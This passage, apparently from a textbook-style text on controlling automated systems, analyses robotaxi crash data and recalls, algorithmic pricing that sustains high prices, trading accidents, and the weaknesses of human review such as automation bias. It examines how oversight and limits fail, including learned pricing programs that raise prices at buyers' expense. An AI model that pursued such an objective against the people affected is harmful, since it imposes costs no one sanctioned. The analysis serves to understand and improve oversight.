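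On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial use in Austin, with no driver to warn. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the cars lack a conventional steering wheel and pedals. NHTSA is examining how Tesla certified them.

### Crashes per mile

Companies must report crashes of driverless cars to NHTSA, but they don't have to report mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, so most of the evidence on crash rates is about Waymo.

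*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most useful independent study, though it is a preprint that has not yet passed peer review. Written by researchers at the insurers' institute, it compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million miles without a driver, and people drove about 222 billion. Both figures exclude motorways, which Waymo's driverless service did not use then.

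The companies had to report trivial contacts that a human driver would never mention to the police. The researchers therefore read each crash description and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would, or might, have reported.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
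| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| One vehicle only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.15 (0.06–0.40) |
| Striking the car in front | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Struck from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Involving a pedestrian | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

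Overall, Waymo's cars crashed 68% less often per mile than human drivers. The intervals for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists include 1, which would mean equal rates, so the study doesn't show whether Waymo did better or worse than human drivers in those crashes.

The result depends heavily on the researchers' judgement. Before this screening, the reports included 372 driverless Waymo crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 4.06. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out. Only 16% of all the crashes they excluded, including other companies', showed any sign of police involvement. Adding back 16% of Waymo's excluded crashes would raise its rate to about 2.3, still well below the human rate.

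In its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million miles in five areas through June 2026, Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. The 95% figure is based on three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. By chance, a long-run average anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8 could produce a count of three, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99% if the human figure is right.

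Waymo adjusts its benchmark for human drivers more than the institute does. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, whereas Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Waymo allows for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report, which would raise the institute's figure to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, because Waymo gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most, and the institute used a wider urban area. The weighting is reasonable, since dense streets tend to have more crashes per mile. But Waymo's own rate of 0.67 is 90% below its benchmark and only about 64% below the institute's adjusted figure. In Phoenix, the allowance for unreported crashes explains nearly all of the difference between the two benchmarks.

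A simpler mistake is to compare a rate of crashes with a rate of crashed vehicles. The United States has about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because many crashes involve more than one vehicle. A taxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so 3.3 is the right figure to compare its rate with.

Insurance claims avoid the problem of police reporting. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Property damage claims were 88% lower than for the general driving population, and bodily injury claims were 92% lower. Compared with recent car models with modern driver assistance, they were 86% and 90% lower. Newer cars therefore explain little of Waymo's advantage, but this study is not independent either,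 because Waymo took part in it.

About half of the Waymo cars in the institute's crash data were empty. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, so they lower the injury count without any improvement in driving. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that used a language model to classify crash reports, estimated the size of this effect. Among fairly serious crashes, 28% of those with driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. The figure was 44% when the driverless car had passengers, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. That estimate rests on only 80 crashes with passengers. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in its car, and that crashes with an inflated airbag in any vehicle also fell by 82%.

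Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same places were involved in only about one per 45 million miles. A fleet with nearly three times the human rate would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of no fatal crashes in 50 million miles. At the human rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about six fatal crashes, and even a count of two would be compatible with that rate. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths alone.

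Outsiders can't calculate a comparable rate for other companies. Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the institute to count, and Waymo had 64, but Cruise published too little about its mileage for outsiders to tell which fleet was safer. Jang's method avoids this problem by comparing the mix of crashes instead of their number. In serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about an eighth as often as they were struck, whereas human drivers do both equally often. This helps show which kinds of crash the cars avoid, but a fleet could have a favourable mix and still crash far too often.

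An incident rate can also mislead when its denominator doesn't match the incidents counted. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divided self-driving incidents in a public database by miles driven in California and got 1.67 incidents per million miles. The incidents came from several places and included near misses, so the paper warns that this figure is not comparable with the human crash rate. Over the years, the raw count rose very slightly and the rate fell, but neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change.

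### Failures inside the permitted area

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

The software had misjudged the collision, and pulling over, normally a sensible way to stop safely, probably made her injuries worse. The car was on a permitted street, so the limits on its location did not protect her. Control failed on both the outcome and limiting harm. Cruise changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after such a crash, and stopped its driverless service that month. Teoh and colleagues name this crash and the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian as the two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

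A software update in August 2025, which changed how Waymo's cars predicted other road users' movements, introduced a fault in how they responded to school buses. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's software had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, some cars stopped for a bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on while its stop arm was still out.

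The fault affected all 3,067 cars with that software. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It found the cause in October and updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November, before it announced the recall. The correction was incomplete. The Austin school district had reported 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote to assure the district about the updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it declined. By January the district's count had reached 24, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026).

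One of the January violations had a different immediate cause, an error by a human remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past.

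Five cars with human drivers passed the same bus during that stop. A fair comparison with human drivers would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars meet, which the district's list doesn't show. Twenty-four violations in 100 encounters would be a very bad record, but 24 in 20,000 might be better than that of local drivers. Waymo's crash rate would not have revealed the fault, because none of the violations caused a crash. A crash rate from 2021 to 2024 could not have predicted it either, since the faulty software did not exist then. The list does show that violations continued after the repair, which was enough to justify further investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed.

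In other recalls, Waymo relied on its control over where its cars drive. On 20 April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio approached a flooded road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected the water and slowed the car but did not stop it. The flood swept the car into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps that same day, then recalled 3,791 vehicles, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. This first repair made cars less likely to encounter floodwater but did not yet change how the driving software responded to it.

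Motorways proved harder for Waymo's cars, which had entered closed construction zones at least 13 times by June 2026. The company recalled 3,871 vehicles and kept them off motorways while it worked on the software, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). After motorway driving resumed, the cars entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, a Vietnamese report on Waymo's November filings. Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain on 6 November, but three more entered closed lanes on 9 November.

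None of these entries caused a crash, but the cars could continue at high speed where a road crew might be working. The limits on the operating area failed in this case, because the cars drove where nobody was supposed to, and the first attempts to correct the problem also failed. The crash comparisons by Waymo and the insurers' institute don't measure this risk, because both exclude motorways.

Another recall in November concerned police officers directing traffic. In May a car had stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from its sensors. The software did not retain the instruction, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. A smaller operating area would help little, since an officer can direct traffic at any junction. Waymo had to change the software, and completed the update on 6 November.

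Waymo had not finished the software repair for closed lanes when it filed the recall. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's motorways in mid-November, and the company then stopped using motorways throughout the United States. Unlike the narrower limits of 6 November, a complete withdrawal doesn't depend on the car recognising a traffic cone.

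## Software confined to one kind of action: pricing and trading

A pricing program can only set a price, much as a recommendation system can only choose what to show someone next. The owner can restrict the pricing program further by fixing a lowest and a highest price and having ordinary code reject anything outside them, just as a taxi company can withdraw its cars from motorways.

Such limits apply to one seller at a time, but the harm to buyers depends on all the sellers together. If one petrol station raises its price, drivers can go to the next one. They have to pay the increase when every station in town makes the same one, though each price may still look ordinary. Competition law generally forbids sellers to agree on such increases, but programs might arrive at the same prices without any agreement.

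### When keeping the price high pays

Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a round while both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 15 for one round. The other then cuts its price as well, and both earn 5 in every later round. As in the chiller controller's objective, $\gamma$ is the weight on the next round compared with the current one. Keeping the price high is worth

$$10+10\gamma+10\gamma^2+\dots=\frac{10}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{and undercutting is worth}\qquad 15+\frac{5\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

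Keeping the price high is at least as good when

$$\gamma\ge\frac{15-10}{15-5}=0.5.$$

*Learning to Charge More* (2025), a theoretical paper, defines the threshold generally as the extra profit from undercutting divided by the difference between the undercutter's profit and the profit under competition. At $\gamma=0.95$, keeping the price high is worth 200, while undercutting is worth 110.

The length of the price war also matters. If it lasts one round, the undercutter gains 5 now and loses 5 later, so undercutting pays for any $\gamma$ below 1. If it lasts two rounds, keeping the price high pays once $\gamma$ reaches about 0.62. The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) used a program that had settled on one round of punishment. That can deter a rival only if the round costs the rival more than it gained by undercutting.

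Many economists reserve the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by such rewards and punishments. Prices can also stay high because nobody has noticed that a cut would be profitable.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether programs would learn to keep prices high by trial and error. They used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one cell for each combination of a state $s$ and an action $a$. The number in the cell, $Q(s,a)$, estimates the total profit, with later rounds counting for less, that will follow from taking that action in that state. After each round the program updates the one cell it has just used:

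$$Q_{t+1}(s,a)=(1-\alpha)\,Q_t(s,a)+\alpha\left[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_t(s',a')\right].$$

Here $r_t$ is the profit from the round, $s'$ is the next state, and $\alpha$ sets how much the new experience changes the old estimate. Suppose a cell holds 100, the round's profit is 10, and the best cell in the next state holds 200. With $\alpha=0.15$ and $\gamma=0.95$, the new value is $0.85\times100+0.15\times(10+190)=115$.

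The state consisted of the prices both sellers had charged in the previous round, so the table could hold a rule such as "if the other seller cut its price, cut mine". The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest number in the table.

In the simulated market, each unit cost its seller 1, and a seller charging $p_i$ sold

$$q_i=\frac{e^{(2-p_i)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}+e^{(2-p_2)/0.25}+1},$$

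where the 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. If each seller thought only about the current round, both would charge about 1.47, the competitive price, at which neither gains by changing its price alone. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.93. From the formula, each seller earns about 0.223 a round at the competitive price and 0.337 at the monopoly price.

Each program could choose among 15 prices, from slightly below the competitive level to slightly above the monopoly level. That makes 225 states, one for each pair of prices, and 3,375 cells, one for each price a program could choose in each state. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings and treated a session as finished when neither program's policy had changed for 100,000 rounds. With settings in the middle of the range, sessions took 850,000 rounds on average.

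They measured the result as a share of the distance between competitive profit $r_N$ and monopoly profit $r_M$:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar r-r_N}{r_M-r_N}.$$

Across the settings, $\Delta$, the share of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits that the programs captured, was between 70% and 90%. In the case studied most closely it was 85%, which gave each program a profit of about 0.32 a round, about 44% more than under competition. Nobody had instructed the programs to collude, and they could communicate only through their prices.

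To see why neither program undercut the other, the team froze both policies and forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its own price in the next round, in one case from 1.78 to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, mostly within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price lost discounted profit, typically 3–4%.

High prices largely disappeared when the programs gave little weight to the future or could not remember the last round, as the theory predicts. $\Delta$ fell to 64% with three sellers and to 56% with four.

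In these sessions, the programs kept every price within the permitted range. They did not exploit an error in the simulator or game their score, as the boat in CoastRunners did. Their score was profit, which is what a seller wants. Buyers would lose out, and neither the score nor the price limits reflected their interests.

### A strategy, or a failure to learn?

One objection is that real sellers can't wait 850,000 rounds, which would take about eight years if prices changed every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start rising long before the policies settle, and that a firm could train its program in a simulator in a few seconds. But in the real market, that program would face one it hadn't trained with. When the researchers paired programs from different sessions, $\Delta$ dropped from 85% to about 20%. It recovered most of the way as the programs kept learning, in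 less than a tenth of the original time, though in a real market that could still mean months of lower profits.

The result also depends on the settings. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that keep trying enough random prices don't collude. It also points out that most of the experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that the method is widely used in real pricing.

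The most damaging objection concerns the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and confirmed the original observation. Prices settled about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, which in this market yields roughly the profit that Calvano and colleagues found. When one program was forced to cut its price, the other again cut its own, and the forced cut lost money in 92% of pairs.

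Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then forced one program to *raise* its price to the monopoly level. The other program responded in nearly the same way, dropping to about 1.51 before prices returned to where they had been. They accept that this alone doesn't refute the idea of a punishment scheme, because such a scheme may react to any departure from the usual prices. But they also traced what each pair of programs would do from all 225 states, and in 89% of pairs every state led back to the same price or cycle of prices. The return after a price cut therefore can't show that these programs recognise cheating, since any other disturbance would have led back to the same prices.

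Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's calculation of the best possible response is harder to explain away. They held the other program's policy fixed and computed the most profitable plan against it, which could involve several price changes in a row. That plan was 17.5% more profitable on average than what the program was doing. In five pairs that they trained until the policies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4%. A program could have profited by undercutting the other in the right way, but the programs had stopped experimenting before they discovered how. Calvano and colleagues had reported that about half of their sessions ended with both programs playing a best response. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that the earlier test considered only a single price change followed by a return to the old policy.

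In another test, each program faced an opponent that kept its price high until it was undercut, then charged the competitive price for good. About 77% of the programs undercut it within four rounds, ending an arrangement that a colluding seller would want to keep. The researchers showed that a table of this size can hold a proper punishment rule by writing two by hand, but training didn't produce one.

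*Learning to Charge More* reaches a compatible conclusion from theory, showing conditions under which sellers always choose the high price without any punishment. On balance, saying that the programs "learned to run a cartel" overstates what this experiment found. The distinction hardly matters to buyers, who pay the same price either way, but it matters more for how long the prices last. A manager who tried a one-day discount against such a program would probably lose money on it and give up, whereas a more patient rival could break the pattern.

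Letting sellers choose from a finer set of prices may also bring prices closer to the competitive level. With the length of training held fixed, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that going from 15 possible prices to 100 brought prices down to about a quarter of the way from competition to monopoly, a $\Delta$ of roughly 37%. Calvano and colleagues had found 70% with 100 prices. The shorter fixed training may account for some of the gap, but the size of the effect in a realistic market remains quite uncertain.

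### Petrol stations in Germany

Petrol stations in Germany must report every price change to a public database, and pricing software advertised as using machine learning became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the database in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, which they describe as the first empirical study of how such software affects competition.

The researchers didn't know which petrol stations had bought the pricing software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour. In an earlier version of the study (Assad and colleagues, 2021), they looked at how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were and how fast it reacted to rivals. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks of each other. About 30% of stations qualified, most of them in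 mid-2017. According to a summary by two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), the version the journal accepted used four measures, including reactions to the oil price and the local weather, and about 20% of stations qualified.

A station might buy the software because its margins were already changing, which would distort a simple comparison. The team therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted the software, reasoning that head offices often support new technology. This method works only if the brands didn't change anything else about their pricing at the same time.

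The results in small markets are the most informative:

| Stations in the area | Who adopted | Change in average margin (2021 version) |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | None that was statistically significant |
| Two | One of them | None |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre, about 38% |

On a 40-litre tank, 3.2 cents a litre comes to about €1.28. Margins rose only when both rivals had adopted the software, which suggests that it weakened competition between them. If it only predicted demand better, a station with no competitors should have gained as well. The pattern is the same across versions of the paper, though the estimate rose from 28% in an early draft listed under Assad's name to almost 40% in the accepted version, which also covers markets with three stations.

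Margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Adopters also became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but their responses to price rises showed no similar change. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs had learned that undercutting was unprofitable. The evidence is consistent with that explanation, but a hand-written rule to match every cut immediately would produce the same responses. Such a rule wouldn't easily explain the delay before margins rose, however. Nobody outside the companies knows how the software works or whether rival stations used the same supplier. The researchers say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

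### What regulators can do about it

Most competition law focuses on communication between firms. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result. By then, tenants and others had filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, alleging that landlords had coordinated through a shared supplier. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, also concerns pricing algorithms shared by two or more firms, so it would not clearly apply to two programs that had learned independently.

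Software has one advantage for investigators, since a court can order a firm to hand it over. Calvano and colleagues suggest that agencies test a suspect program in a simulation of its industry, and Clark and Ershov suggest doing this before the program goes into use. The 2026 results make such a test harder to design, because the obvious method, forcing a single price cut and watching how the rival responds, would have classed nearly all of the 1,024 pairs as punishers.

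An investigator can learn more by pairing each program with one it hasn't trained with. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this with learning switched off, prices fell most of the way to the competitive level. This suggests that a new competitor, or an order to retrain, could bring the high prices down. But programs that are still learning may raise them again.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Trading programs also have few possible actions, since they mostly place and cancel orders. The two best-known accidents both involved hand-written software rather than learned strategies. One came from a crude selling rule that interacted badly with other traders' programs, and the other from a faulty installation.

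On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010). Investors were already nervous about European debt, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are bets on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. *Crash Cart*, a statement by a CFTC commissioner, puts the contracts' value at over \$4 billion (Chilton, 2010).

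WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the program sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The rule used volume as a proxy for how much the market could absorb. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, bought the first contracts. As volume rose, the selling program sent even more orders, according to CNNMoney's *SEC CFTC flash crash* (2010).

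A simple model shows how this can run away. Let $S_t$ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute $t$ and $B$ the trading that has nothing to do with it. If each contract it sells changes hands $k$ times in that minute, counting the original sale, then

$$S_{t+1}=0.09\,(B+kS_t).$$

With $k=5$, the program ends up selling about 80% faster than it would if it responded only to outside trading. With $k=10$, it sells ten times as fast. With $k$ above about 11, sales grow every minute without limit, even though no new buyer has arrived.

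The fall spread to other markets within minutes as traders exploited the price differences between them. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for some minutes longer, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those just before the crash. Chilton said there was no one culprit.

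### Do halts work?

A *circuit breaker* stops trading for a set time after a large price move. A *price limit* rejects orders outside a band around the recent price. Both depend only on prices, so they apply regardless of what a trading program is doing or who wrote it.

The five-second pause is encouraging, but it is one case, and nobody can know what prices would have done without it. In March 2020 American exchanges halted all share trading for 15 minutes on four days, each time after the S&P 500 had fallen 7%. The index did not reach the next threshold, a 13% fall, on any of those days. The halts may have helped, but the selling might also have eased without them.

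China's circuit breaker, which took effect at the start of January 2016, worked less well. It halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market early after a 7% fall. On two of the first four trading days, the market reached the 7% threshold within minutes of reopening from the first halt, and the authorities suspended the scheme. Investors may have rushed to sell before the market closed, and the small gap between the thresholds would have encouraged this. Halts seem better suited to a brief shortage of buyers, as in 2010, than to a fall in which many people want to sell and fear being locked in.

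### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A pre-trade check examines each order before it leaves the broker, much as a shield examines a learned system's proposed actions. It therefore acts earlier than a trading halt, which comes after prices have moved. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to block erroneous or duplicate orders and any order that would take the firm past a preset financial limit.

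Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, showed in 2012 what can happen without such a check. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, begins with an old function in Knight's order router, the program that splits customers' orders and sends the pieces to exchanges. Knight had stopped using the function in 2003 but left it in the router. In 2005 programmers moved the part that counted how many shares the function had already traded. They never retested the function, which could no longer detect when an order was complete.

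In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers. A technician missed the eighth, and nobody checked the work. The new code reused a switch that had once activated the old function.

Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's system sent staff 97 automatic e-mails that named the old function before the market opened at 9:30. The e-mails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, the eighth server received customers' orders, activated the old function and kept sending out pieces of orders that had already been filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades from 212 small orders, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. The prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them.

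The staff tried to fix the fault while the router was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about \$3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold shares it didn't own) about \$3.15 billion. Knight lost more than \$460 million closing these positions.

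One of Knight's limits capped the price of each order, but it didn't cover orders that arrived before the market opened, as these 212 had. Another set a maximum of \$2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up. If the positions had grown at an even pace, they would have passed that figure in about a second, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop an order. Knight's main monitoring tool showed positions after the trades had happened, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

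The SEC mentions two simple safeguards that Knight lacked: a second person to check the installation, and a comparison of the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Either would probably have prevented most of the loss, and neither requires understanding why the router failed. Knight paid a \$12 million penalty in the first case under the 2010 rule (SEC, 2013).

The case is strong evidence that brokers need these checks, but it doesn't show how often the checks work, since a firm whose filter rejects a flood of bad orders has little reason to publicise it. A rule requiring the checks was also not enough to make Knight adopt them. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The review mostly listed existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, and it didn't consider what would happen if the router itself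 malfunctioned.

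## People who review the system's decisions

*Oversight* means that people review a system's decisions and can correct or stop it. Nobody at Knight acted on the warning e-mails, but many organisations make one person explicitly responsible for catching a machine's errors, such as a radiologist who confirms a program's reading of a scan or a driver who sits in a test car.

A reviewer needs time, information the system lacks, the skill to judge, the authority to overrule, and a reason to use that authority. Suppose a program decides benefit claims and clerks check its decisions. A clerk with 400 claims in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and can do little more than look for oddities. Extra time won't help much if the clerk sees only the form that the program has already read, because the mistake may come from something the form leaves out. A phone call to the claimant might reveal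 it. (A pattern of errors across thousands of claims may stay hidden until long after release, however carefully clerks check each one.)

A clerk who has never decided a claim unaided may not recognise a bad decision. A clerk who needs a manager's signature for every reversal will probably request few. If clerks must explain their decision only when they overrule the program, agreeing with it is safer for them. Reviewers who have authority but judge badly can also do damage. A Waymo car passed a school bus because a remote assistant mistakenly answered "No".

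### Errors removed and errors added

Suppose the program gets 200 of 10,000 claims wrong. The clerks catch 60% of these errors, or 120, which leaves 80. They also wrongly overturn 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, which adds 98 new errors and brings the total to 178. The office could truthfully report that its clerks catch 60% of the program's errors, but their review has reduced the number of wrong decisions by only 11%.

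More generally, let $p$ be the share of the program's decisions that are wrong, $c$ the share of those that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is

$$p(1-c)+(1-p)f,$$

which is lower than $p$ only if

$$p>\frac{f}{c+f}.$$

With $c=0.6$ and $f=0.01$, the threshold is about 1.6%, or 164 errors in 10,000 claims. If engineers improve the program until it makes only 100 errors, the same clerks will miss 40 of them and add 99 of their own, leaving 139. A more accurate system therefore needs reviewers who raise fewer false alarms.

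These totals give every error the same weight. If the program's errors leave people without rent money and the clerks' errors only delay a payment, 178 errors of both kinds may do much less harm than 200 serious ones.

The clerks also don't have to review everything. Suppose the program can pick out the 1,000 decisions it is least certain about, and these contain 120 of the 200 errors. Clerks who check only those, with the same accuracy as before, correct 72 errors and add about 9. That leaves 137 errors and takes a tenth of the work. But the clerks never see the mistakes the program is confident about, so this works only if the program tends to be uncertain when it is wrong.

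### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

The example assumes that the clerks' accuracy is fixed, but seeing a machine's answer can change a reviewer's judgement. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make people doubt it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) as the clearest measurement of the effect.

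Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast X-ray looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, though no such product existed. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
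|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the X-rays would have got 70% of the last 40 mammograms right. If the percentages in the table hold for those 40, the inexperienced readers got about 62% right, the moderately experienced 64% and the very experienced 71%, so the first two groups would have done better by copying every suggestion.

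The drop from about 80% to 20% overstates the harm of bad advice, though, because it compares bad advice with good advice rather than with no advice. An error rate of 30% is also high for a product that a hospital would buy, which could make the measured effect larger or smaller than it would be in practice. For example, readers who see so many errors have more chances to become suspicious than readers whose software is nearly always right.

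*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, published in 2025, compares readings of brain scans with and without an AI program's marks. Nine readers looked at 20 scans both ways and rated how strongly they suspected an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). On some scans, the program had marked a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and in 7 with them. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones.

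This result suggests that expertise helps, but the 30 readings per group probably came from only three people, and the very experienced readers in the mammogram experiment still followed many of the wrong suggestions. Expertise seems to reduce automation bias without reliably removing it.

Warnings may not stop reviewers from relying too much on a system. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review, describes work on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed incorrect advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In pathology, an AI assistant improved readers' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases, where an independent opinion would have been most useful.

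Another 2026 study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, asked radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) why they revised their assessments after seeing an AI program's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the output drew their attention to something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted the program more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the program. If a hospital treats the residents' growing confidence as independent confirmation, it is partly counting the program's output twice.

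People can also reject good advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from five radiology societies, warns of both this and automation bias. In the benefits office, automation bias lowers $c$ and unwarranted distrust raises $f$, so trying to reduce one can easily make the other worse.

### People and systems together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments dating from January 2020 to June 2023. The experiments compared people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

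Martech Zone, a marketing site, puts the gap at 0.23 standard deviations, which is usually considered small, but wrongly describes the combination as worse than either alone. The Brighter Side of News' *Do humans and AI work better together or alone?* reports that combinations generally beat people working alone but often fell short of the AI alone. Giving clerks a good program should therefore reduce errors, but adding clerks where a good program already works alone may increase them.

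According to MIT Sloan (2024), combinations of people and AI often fell short in decision-making and showed more promise in creative work. They also tended to succeed where people outperformed the AI. This fits the benefits office example, where a reviewer who is no better than the program has little to contribute. Review is mostly decision-making, and if this pattern holds, human checks will become harder to justify on average accuracy as systems improve.

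A reviewer who slightly lowers a system's accuracy on routine cases may still be worth having if he or she stops one disaster. Experiments with 40 mammograms provide little information about this, so the evidence has to come from accidents.

### Two Patriot shootings

The American Patriot system detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and fires interceptors at the hostile ones. Its classification rules were conventional software, but its crews, like the radiologists, had to decide whether to accept its classifications.

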